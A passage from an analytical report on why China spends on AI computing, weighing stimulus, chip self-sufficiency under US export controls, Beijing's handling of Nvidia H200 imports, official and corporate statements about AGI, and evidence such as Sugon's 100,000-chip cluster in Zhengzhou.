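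Stimulus probably explains only a small part of China's AI spending. Most of the 932 billion yuan comes from companies that invest for their own commercial reasons, using profits, loans and new shares. Beijing could more easily order the three state-owned telecom operators to build for the sake of economic growth, but their computing budgets are only about 8% of the total.

The policy banks could add more. If all 138 billion yuan had gone to computing, it would equal about 15% of this year's total. The real share must be much lower, because that sum also covers consumer projects and the rest of the digital economy. But the money covers only the first part of each project's cost, so it may have led to more construction than it paid for.

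Stimulus explains so little of the companies' spending that something else must explain why that spending doubled. This makes every other explanation slightly more likely, including AGI expectations, but improved chip supply and growing demand already account for much of the increase.

Stimulus matters more as a motive for the computing centres that local governments finance, which Rhodium's figure mostly leaves out. This motive is most plausible in a city that has lost its land revenue, has few AI companies and builds a centre without first finding customers. There, stimulus could be the main reason for the project, though it would be hard to distinguish from the mayor's wish for promotion.

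## Self-sufficiency under American export controls

Every computing centre needs chips, and since 2022 the United States has limited which ones China can buy. These limits give China a reason to spend heavily on chips regardless of any belief about AGI. Phones, cars, banks, power grids and weapons all depend on chips, so a foreign government that can cut off the supply can hurt almost any Chinese industry.

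To use invented numbers, suppose China's leaders see a 20% chance that the United States will cut off most chips, which would cost the economy 2,000 billion yuan. They could justify spending up to 400 billion yuan on a domestic supply that prevented the loss, without considering AI at all. The Big Fund raised less than 400 billion yuan in its third round.

The United States spent a similar amount for similar reasons, so a government can evidently put about $50 billion into chips without expecting AGI. Wang compares the Big Fund's third round, worth $47.5 billion, with the $52.7 billion in the American CHIPS Act. Congress passed that law in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, largely because it worried about relying on factories in Asia and about competition from China.

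### A protected market and higher prices

Export controls also attract private money to Chinese chipmakers, because they hold back Nvidia, the strongest competitor. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero by late 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon had struggled to win customers because developers were used to Nvidia's software, but customers who could no longer get Nvidia's chips had to look elsewhere. Caixin Global's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026) describes an unprecedented boom among the Chinese chipmakers and attributes it to the American controls and growing demand for computing power.

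The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) summarises a research note from CICC, the state-backed broker that later invested in DeepSeek. CICC said that China had concentrated its AI spending on chips and other underlying technology because it couldn't freely buy advanced chips. American companies could, so they spent on data centres and electricity.

Scarcity also inflates the spending figures. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

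Some companies also pay suppliers early. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as its capital spending of 59 billion. A company that fears shortages has good reason to prepay, whatever it believes about AGI.

Orders are even less reliable evidence than spending, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with American rules. The orders equal a quarter of Rhodium's estimate for all Chinese AI capital spending this year, but Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10% of them, according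 to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

### The Big Fund's three rounds

The Big Fund predates both the current AI boom and the main American controls. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank supplied most of its money. According to Wang, the first round supported companies along the whole supply chain, including the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment suppliers NAURA and Piotech.

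| Big Fund round | Amount raised | AI breakthrough before it | American restriction before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | none on this scale | no broad chip controls |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | AlphaGo, a Google program, beats the best Go players, 2016 and 2017 | sales bans on the telecom equipment makers ZTE, 2018, and Huawei, 2019 |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | ChatGPT, November 2022 | controls on advanced AI chips, October 2022, tightened in 2023 |

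Wang connects the 2019 round with AlphaGo and the 2024 round with ChatGPT. But the 2019 round also followed American restrictions on Huawei, and the 2024 round followed the chip controls, so their dates can't show what motivated them.

Other evidence also suggests that AGI was an unlikely motive for the 2019 round. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, finds that before generative AI, Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Leaders who saw AI that way are very unlikely to have raised 204 billion yuan for chips because they expected AGI. The round also came three years after AlphaGo's most famous victory but only months after the ban on Huawei.

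That leaves it unclear whether belief in AGI contributed to the 2024 round, and the round's size doesn't help much to settle the question. It was 69% larger than the 2019 round, which was 47% larger than the first. The increase was somewhat steeper after ChatGPT, but the 2022 controls were also much broader than the bans on ZTE and Huawei, and Wang says the money was meant for chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips.

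The rounds also came five years apart, so officials may have raised each new one partly because the money from the last was running out. In that case, neither AI breakthroughs nor sanctions would explain the timing, though they could still explain the amounts.

Even when Chinese AI spending follows new American export controls by only a few days, the timing is weak evidence that the controls prompted it. The national AI fund appeared in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, but two ministries are unlikely to have designed a 60-billion-yuan fund in that time.

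### What Beijing refused, and what it let in

Belief in AGI and the pursuit of self-sufficiency lead to different decisions when China has to choose between American computing power now and a stronger domestic chip industry later. China has faced that choice since 2025 and has mostly turned down the American chips.

In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged the big technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. The main chip on offer was the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, so China gave up fairly little by refusing it.

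That December, President Trump made a better offer, agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. Washington began reviewing applications in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

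Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had earned nothing from the H200 there and didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

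Beijing relented slightly that month. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they needed and why. Beijing had held back partly because large imports of American chips could harm its own chip industry and partly because it saw a cybersecurity risk. Soaring demand for AI chips contributed to the change.

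Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that the companies also had to explain why Chinese chips wouldn't meet their needs. Analysts quoted there called the decision a middle-ground solution that would ease a shortage of chips for training frontier models and give Chinese chipmakers more time. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, the running of finished models.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run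 them.

By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing still hadn't approved large imports, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. At the price a year earlier, roughly 2 million yuan for a server with eight chips, they would be worth about $22 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The stockpile may be smaller than reported, or Nvidia may not have counted most of it as sales to China. Even a quarter of the reported number would be 150,000 chips, far more than the lots of about 10,000 that several companies are known to have received.

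On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. Kress, who was then also interim chief executive, gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and that Nvidia's chief executive had stepped down the previous week. Beijing's reluctance was therefore only one of several possible causes.

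### What refusal would cost a believer

A government that believed AGI would arrive within a few years would expect to lose a lot by leaving those chips in Hong Kong. Its labs need computing power to train better models, and if they fell behind in the year that mattered, they couldn't catch up later. The reported stockpile would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips. ChinaTalk's Believer blamed American export controls for the lack of such clusters in China. That explanation was reasonable in 2025, but it is much weaker for 2026, when Washington had approved the chips and Beijing kept most of them out.

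Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leadership that expects AGI would refuse the chips 25% of the time, and one that doesn't would refuse them 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.42, so an analyst who began with a 20% probability that the leadership expects AGI should lower it to 9% after a refusal. The result depends on how many good reasons a leadership that expects AGI could have for refusing, and it could have several.

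Beijing cites security as a reason for restricting American chips. A chip with a hidden weakness might let American agencies spy on a lab or shut it down, and leaders who expected AGI would want to protect their best labs most of all. But in July Beijing allowed American chips for training frontier models, the use for which such leaders would most fear sabotage. Perhaps a closed training cluster is easier to guard than servers that handle the public's data. Even so, the exception makes it harder to believe that security was the main reason for the restrictions.

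Beijing may also have been bargaining. It turned down the H20 in 2025, and by the end of the year Washington was offering the much stronger H200. Beijing may have hoped that holding out again would get it Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still restricts. But a government that expected AGI soon would be less willing to wait. If Beijing was holding out for a better offer, the new American rules in November suggest that the strategy failed.

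Refusing American chips also sets China back less if its companies can use them in other countries. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese companies obtain advanced chips through third countries and rent computing power remotely, and that Alibaba has better access to overseas data centres than Tencent. A Chinese engineer can train a model in a foreign data centre without any chips entering China. Washington could close this route too, as Rhodium warns, so it is unreliable for a long programme.

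Leaders might also expect AGI much later. If they think it is fifteen years away, they lose little by doing without American chips for one year. This is plausible, but a Believer who accepts it concedes most of the case, because the dispute is about whether leaders expect AGI within a few years.

The best reason a believer in AGI could have for turning down American chips is that China can rely only on domestic ones in a long race. Washington can stop sales at any time, and a lab that built its systems around the H200 in August couldn't count on getting more by the end of November. Chinese chipmakers also need large, demanding customers to help them improve their software, and developers have little reason to leave Nvidia's software while they can still buy its chips. Leaders who trust the government's 2027 target for a secure supply of AI technology may think they are giving up only a year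 or so of American computing power.

This explains why Beijing would favour Chinese chips, but not why it let in so few American ones. Chinese factories can't meet demand, so importing a few hundred thousand H200s for training would probably have taken few sales from them. A government in a hurry could have imported every H200 on offer, used them for training, and kept inference for Chinese chips. Beijing announced roughly that split in July, but then let several companies import only about a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Each company got about 10,000 chips, which looks more like a quota than an attempt to back the best lab. For comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times.

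Together, these reasons might raise a believer's chance of refusing from 25% to 45%. The analyst's estimate would then fall from 20% to 16%, instead of to 9%. The refusal still counts against AGI expectations in Beijing, but not nearly enough to rule them out. It isn't evidence against such expectations in the companies, which wanted far more chips than they were allowed.

### Chinese chips for state-funded data centres

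In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators went further and told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. A private company in the north-west that had received state money and planned to use Nvidia chips suspended its data centre project before construction began.

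The people who described the rule to reporters didn't know whether it covered the whole country or only some provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as in force with no end date, but the entry dates from the day the news broke. If the rule is national, it could affect a lot of construction. Government tenders show more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some.

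Local governments also use rewards, such as the higher rate that Beijing's computing vouchers pay for Chinese-made computing power.

Removing working chips from a data centre probably did the frontier labs little harm, although it looks like another sacrifice that a believer in AGI would avoid. Many local centres had chips too weak for large models anyway, and the internet companies did much of their work in their own data centres, which the rule covers only if they took state money. The main effect was to give Huawei and its rivals guaranteed customers. The rule is therefore strong evidence that Beijing wants self-sufficiency, but only weak evidence about whether it believes in AGI.

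Relying on domestic chips may also make Chinese spending look more ambitious than it is. If Chinese chips are slower, a data centre needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work.

### Money for chips or for labs

Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favouring chips over frontier labs even if it invests more aggressively in AI. A month after that forecast, state investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek, a small sum compared with the state's Big Fund for chips.

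The preference for chips may be consistent with AGI expectations, even though the labs are the ones trying to build AGI. A lab can't train anything without chips, however much money it has. In 2026, DeepSeek had more willing investors than it wanted but still had to pay steeply rising prices for servers. A government that wanted AGI might sensibly leave the labs to private investors and spend its own money on chip factories, which take years to build and may never make a profit.

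Labs won't always find money so easily. Rhodium finds that a lack of finance and the chip shortage already limit AI investment in China, and that further growth probably depends on the stock market. If share prices fell and the state let the leading labs run out of money while it kept building chip factories, its preference for chips would be much better evidence that it doesn't expect AGI.

For now, chip spending is hard to interpret because self-sufficiency is both a rival explanation for it and a means to AGI. Leaders who expect AGI would expect to lose more from a cut-off. In the example of a 20% chance of losing 2,000 billion yuan, they would spend up to 400 billion on domestic chips. If AGI doubled the possible loss to 4,000 billion, they would spend up to 800 billion. But leaders who think AGI is a fantasy, and see a 40% chance of losing 2,000 billion, would also spend up to 800 billion,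 and they might build the same factories and hire the same engineers.

China's refusal of Nvidia's chips helps a little to distinguish belief in AGI from the pursuit of self-sufficiency, because refusing them makes sense for leaders who believe in AGI only if they expect good Chinese chips to arrive first. Leaders who expected AGI by 2028 would have needed great confidence in SMIC to leave the H200s in Hong Kong, while those who expected it in 2040 would have had time to wait for Chinese chips.

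## What official documents and company leaders say about AGI

Whether it makes sense for China to turn down American chips depends on when its leaders expect AGI, so analysts look for clues in what those leaders write and say. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence" and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". An official who uses the term may mean human-level AI, or only a chatbot that can both translate letters and write code. English translations often use "AGI" for both.

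### How analysts read policy texts

Analysts of Chinese politics give a phrase more weight if it appears in a high-ranking document. Five-Year Plans are near the top. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, says they influence budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years. A ministry's notice has less authority, and a city's measures apply only in that city. The Politburo makes policy at its regular meetings and also holds study sessions, in which an outside expert leads a discussion. These sessions can show which subjects the leaders consider important, according to Interpret: China, a translation project at the think tank CSIS, but they don't commit anyone to spending money.

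A goal in a document's title counts for more than an item in a long list of research topics. The verb matters too, because officials told to "fully implement" a policy have to produce results, but they can comply with an instruction to "explore" something by funding a few studies.

After leaders approve a new phrase, Party media often publish articles explaining what it means. These articles are useful because a short phrase can be read in several ways, but the leaders may not have checked every article.

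These methods were designed to work out what the leadership wants officials to do. They are less reliable for working out what it believes, because a leader who doubts that AGI is near might still order research on it as insurance.

### From a research topic to a Five-Year Plan

The State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, mentioned AGI only in passing. One of its many research topics was "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", as quoted in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a much-advertised AI "megaproject" had only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

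The Politburo first used the term AGI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. It stressed developing AGI and an "innovation ecosystem" for it in the official summary of a meeting on the economy. ChinaTalk's Believer thinks the members must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about AGI that spring. The Skeptic replies that they may have meant large language models like the one behind ChatGPT, which are general-purpose in the ordinary sense.

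A People's Daily article published a couple of months later supports the Skeptic. It referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. It used "general-purpose AI" to mean systems that can do several kinds of task, and described them as still at an early stage. The industry ministry's response was also modest, grouping AGI projects with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and setting them a very small computing target.

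People's Daily has also published bolder claims. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who runs Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote there that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI". "Strong AI" is a clearer term for human-level intelligence, so Gao probably meant something close to AGI. But he was a scientist writing under his own name, and his laboratory would benefit if the leadership agreed with him.

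The city of Beijing issued its own AGI measures within a month of the Politburo meeting. Johnson describes plans to pool computing power from several clouds, build open training datasets and fund research on large models. The city also promised to explore "new paths" to AGI through robotics and brain-inspired systems, so at least some of the drafters were thinking beyond chatbots. They also listed more ordinary uses in city government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

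In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American investors, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. The official headline urged officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications", in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, an expert forum hosted at Stanford, concluded that DeepSeek's success hadn't changed China's strategy. In this reading, China thinks it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without winning a race to AGI.

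The State Council's AI+ initiative followed in August 2025, with targets of more than 70% adoption for AI agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council wants China to be an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The adoption targets measure how widely people use the technology rather than what the best models can do, so China could meet them with AI much weaker than AGI.

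In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan had already listed AGI as a research topic, so this is true only if that mention is too minor to count. Either way, AGI now appears in the country's most important planning document.

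Concordia AI considers the new wording deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" implies neither a near-term date nor confidence in any one approach. The planners also called for both industry-specific and general-purpose models, and gave robots a lot of attention. Concordia AI counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that it focuses mainly on productive use. The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mostly as a field of frontier science, so the emphasis has shifted from research towards applications even though the planners have added AGI.

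The phrase may not have been new either, since the city of Beijing had used almost the same words three years earlier. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang asked for forward-looking strategies on "new technologies and pathways" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The planners may have reused familiar wording without any change in what the leadership expected.

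### Statements since July 2026

Since the plan came out, the leadership has talked much more about applications than about AGI. On 15 July 2026, Xinhua published an article on Xi's AI policy that summed up the AI content of three Five-Year Plans in one sentence. For the newest plan, it mentioned the order to "fully implement" AI+ and left out the call to explore AGI. A writer with so little space would naturally choose the main policy, so the omission shows that AGI ranks below AI+, but not that the leadership has rejected AGI.

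Two days later Xi gave his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth. He did not mention AGI in any of his four main points, but he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said AI must be a "trusted tool" that always stays under human control. Near the end of the Chinese text, he called for timely measures against loss of control.

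Xi's concern about losing control of AI suggests that he takes very capable AI seriously, since he would have little reason to worry about this if he thought of AI only as better factory software. But his concern doesn't show when he expects very capable AI to arrive.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains different interpretations of the official concern with safety. Triolo called Xi's remarks on it groundbreaking. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly meant security and control of information. A third contributor, Kristy Loke, focused on Xi's promise to share AI with other countries, and argues that Beijing is implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive. But Graylin mentions reports from the same month that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the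 country's most capable models.

In September, Xi and President Trump agreed to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called them an "AI dialogue", but the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration had begun to use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In American accounts of the talks, "super intelligence" therefore means only AI, but readers could easily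 take it as a sign that Xi expects machines far beyond human ability.

Xi spoke about AI applications again in November, when China hosted the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In his keynote at the APEC CEO Summit 2026, he told business leaders about factory and farm robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery. The next day, at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting, he urged governments to "encourage the broad application of AI".

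### The case that AGI is central

Johnson has made the most detailed argument that AGI is central to Chinese policy, starting from the official term "new-generation AI". Because the 2017 plan included general intelligence under that term, Johnson takes later uses of it to include general intelligence too. But general intelligence was one research topic among many, and officials who repeat a broad term don't necessarily have every part of it in mind. Johnson's article is also inconsistent, because it quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan but then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using that term.

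Johnson also relies on Xi's calls for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI, and in 2025 he asked for advances in basic theory, methods and tools and told the Politburo to "win the advantage". Johnson concludes that the 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, even though Xi never used the term, and that the 2025 session tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable. But Xi's language was general enough to apply to batteries or vaccines. Since he was talking about AI, AGI could have been part of what he meant, but so could better chips or more reliable chatbots.

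"Frontier" often refers to technologies other than AI. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI+ and better governance of AI, according to Yicai. In a separate sentence it called for breakthroughs in frontier technology and the development of "future industries". Its January study session on those industries covered nuclear fusion and quantum computing, among other areas, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). That month Xi also called AI "epoch-making" and ranked it with quantum computing and biotechnology as a frontier technology, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). A general call for frontier breakthroughs is therefore weak evidence that Beijing expects AGI.

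The word "general" can also be misread. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate the development of "general large models and industry-specific large models". The ministry was contrasting models for many purposes with models for one industry, and most chatbots are already general in this sense. Johnson instead reads the phrase as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

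Johnson has a better argument about how applications relate to research. If the party expects widespread use of AI to bring growth and legitimacy while research leads towards AGI, then its enthusiasm for applications isn't evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. This is plausible, since companies also pay for frontier research with income from ordinary products. But it makes the theory very hard to test, because almost no Chinese AI policy could count against it if AI in factories is part of the pursuit of AGI.

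Even if AGI is central to the strategy, the leadership may still think it is decades away. Johnson argues that the party considers AGI both attainable and necessary, but takes the timeline from AI+, whose milestones run to 2035.

### Local programmes with AGI in the name

Local governments have used the term much more openly than the central leadership. The earliest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its researchers want to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI in the strong sense. The institute opened two years before ChatGPT, so its founders weren't following the trend ChatGPT started. But a government can fund one research institute without much confidence that AGI is near.

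The later programmes look more like attempts to follow a trend. In December 2023, eight months after the Politburo used the term, Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Ulanqab, with more than 120 companies taking part. Within days, Anhui was co-hosting a national competition with a nearly identical name, which attracted over 300 teams. Johnson reports that the winners could get financing and publicity, and in some cases subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to Anhui.

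Anhui's subsidies, like other cities' computing vouchers, were meant to attract companies. Ulanqab had a data-centre industry to promote. Graylin says superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and a competition can help with at least the first three. The organisers could have replaced "general AI" with "large models" in the name and changed almost nothing else. ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes a similar point about the AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, whose details emphasise healthcare, government services and urban management.

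Shanghai's April 2025 programme has more scientific content. It names five research areas, including robots that learn through physical interaction, brain-inspired systems and AI for science. Some of these could lead towards AGI, but the list is broad enough that many ambitious AI projects could apply without aiming for AGI.

These programmes show that "AGI" had become a useful word for local officials. They are weak evidence of what Xi himself expects, especially since he complained in 2025 about how many local projects involved AI.

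### What the leadership's silence shows

ChinaTalk and Concordia AI find that Beijing is cautious about AGI and mainly interested in applications. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, reaches a similar conclusion. This reading fits the texts better than Johnson's does, but it also assumes that leaders who expected AGI soon would talk about it more.

Chinese leaders might have good reasons not to talk about AGI publicly. A speech about reaching it first could lead Washington to tighten its chip controls. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", but the Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to reassure Americans. Such a speech might also alarm Chinese workers, and the leadership is already concerned about jobs. Concordia AI notes that the Five-Year Plan mentions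 AI's effect on employment several times. Xi's speeches to foreign guests in Shanghai and Shenzhen are therefore poor evidence of what he privately expects.

Silence about AGI in domestic policy documents is harder to explain away. Officials and fund managers learn what Beijing wants largely from the wording of published documents. If the leadership wanted ministries, banks and provinces to prepare for AGI, it would have to tell many people, and foreign analysts would probably notice. But it could keep a small programme secret, or leave the work to companies and say nothing. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence against a national mobilisation for AGI, but weaker evidence about whether the leadership believes in AGI.

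China's leadership is no longer completely silent about AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that "nobody in Zhongnanhai", the leaders' compound in Beijing, was "feeling the AGI". Since then, AGI has entered the Five-Year Plan, and Xi has talked about thinking machines and loss of control. The texts are now consistent with a leadership that considers AGI possible and wants some research on it, but isn't organising the economy around it. They would look much the same if the leaders expected AGI in 2045 or if they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2030.

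### What company leaders say

Company leaders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and MiniMax's Yan Junjie compared the road to AGI with the Long March. According to Johnson, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people.

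Company leaders don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Wu has described it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Wu argues that such AI would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of the world's GDP. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. Someone with this view could invest heavily for commercial reasons without believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting power over the rest.

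Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Alibaba rents out computing power, and its customers will rent more if they think AI will soon do most of their work. Start-up founders need to attract researchers and investors. But commercial interest doesn't always lead executives to promise AGI. Robin Li of Baidu, which also sells AI, has said that today's most powerful AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Li Kaifu's start-up 01.AI had moved away from building large general models by early 2025.

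The government has heard these ambitions directly. In early 2025 Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The meeting with Li was reportedly about the draft of the annual Government Work Report. The final report promoted AI+, the wide use of large models, and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang asked Li to back AGI, he failed. The Skeptic also notes that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD.

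Liang's statements are more credible than most because he put his own money into DeepSeek, as the largest investor in its first funding round.

Before that round, DeepSeek had relied entirely on its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, for funding. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns and were reluctant to support real innovation, and he has said that DeepSeek can't afford the largest models. Ranking companies' belief in AGI by their spending in those years would have put DeepSeek far below a telecom operator like China Mobile.

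## Tests that could tell the motives apart

Total budgets and official speeches fit several motives, so the details of the spending can be more useful. A mayor who wants a promotion and a leader who expects AGI might spend the same amount, but they would probably buy different things, put them in different places and give up different things to pay for them.

### What each motive predicts

The table lists what we would expect to see if each motive were the main one. Where two cells share a letter, we would expect the same thing under both motives, so seeing it doesn't help tell them apart.

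| Main motive | Purchases | Concentration | When spending rises | Sacrifices | Treatment of waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI expectations | the best chips from any country, stakes in frontier labs, chip factories (a) | a few very large clusters, each reserved for one lab or a few | after advances in AI | other priorities, including ordinary customers' access to chips | years of losses are acceptable (f) |
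| Ordinary industrial policy | the whole supply chain, and AI for factories and services | many companies at first, few later | after Beijing names the industry (d) | investors' profits | tolerance at first, then cuts |
| Promotion | computing centres and anything else superiors can count | a project in every city (c) | after Beijing names the industry (d), and early in an official's term | the city's future budgets (e) | officials hide it or leave it to a successor |
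| Stimulus | building work, Chinese-made equipment (b) | many places (c) | when growth slows | future public budgets (e) | acceptable while it keeps people building |
| Self-sufficiency | chip factories (a), Chinese-made equipment (b) | a few chipmakers, with data centres anywhere | after foreign restrictions | faster foreign chips | years of losses are acceptable (f) |

Promotion and stimulus would produce two of the same patterns, so they are hard to tell apart even with good data. AGI expectations differ from the other motives mainly in how concentrated the spending would be, when it would happen and what would be sacrificed for it. Timing has been little help, because ChatGPT and the American chip controls arrived within two months of each other. The clearest evidence on sacrifices is that Beijing turned away most of the Nvidia chips it could have had, which counts modestly against AGI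 expectations. The concentration of spending remains to be tested.

The table covers only the state's motives. A company such as ByteDance might build an enormous cluster simply because it has customers for it.

### 100,000 chips in Zhengzhou

In early 2025 the concentration test counted against belief in AGI as the motive, because China's chips were spread over many small clusters. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that even an industry ministry project on AGI aimed at data centres with just 1,024 processors.

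On 10 July 2026 the supercomputer maker Sugon announced that it had finished a cluster of 100,000 chips in Zhengzhou, Henan. Xinhua reported that the cluster, Sugon 8000, used Chinese designs for its chips, storage and network. It has nearly a hundred times as many chips as the ministry's project had aimed for. The Skeptic's description of China is out of date, and so is the Believer's view that export controls ruled out such clusters.

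It is less clear how many of the chips were running. Chik reported in the South China Morning Post in April that the site had grown from 30,000 chips to 60,000 in two months. In a May filing to the Shanghai stock exchange, Sugon described the site as six clusters of about 10,000 chips each. Three weeks after the July announcement, a spokesperson for the national planning agency still said that 60,000 chips were running there (刘, 2026, *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). The spokesperson may have used an old figure, or Sugon may have installed the other 40,000 without yet switching them on. Sugon also had a reason to publicise the larger number, since it was trying to raise up to 8 billion yuan from investors, partly to develop its next generation of clusters.

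The cluster's buyer and price don't seem to be public. National ministries initiated the supercomputing network it belongs to, according to People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026), and Sugon has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so public money probably paid for much of the cluster. But Sugon helps to run computing centres as well as build them, so it may have contributed some of its own money.

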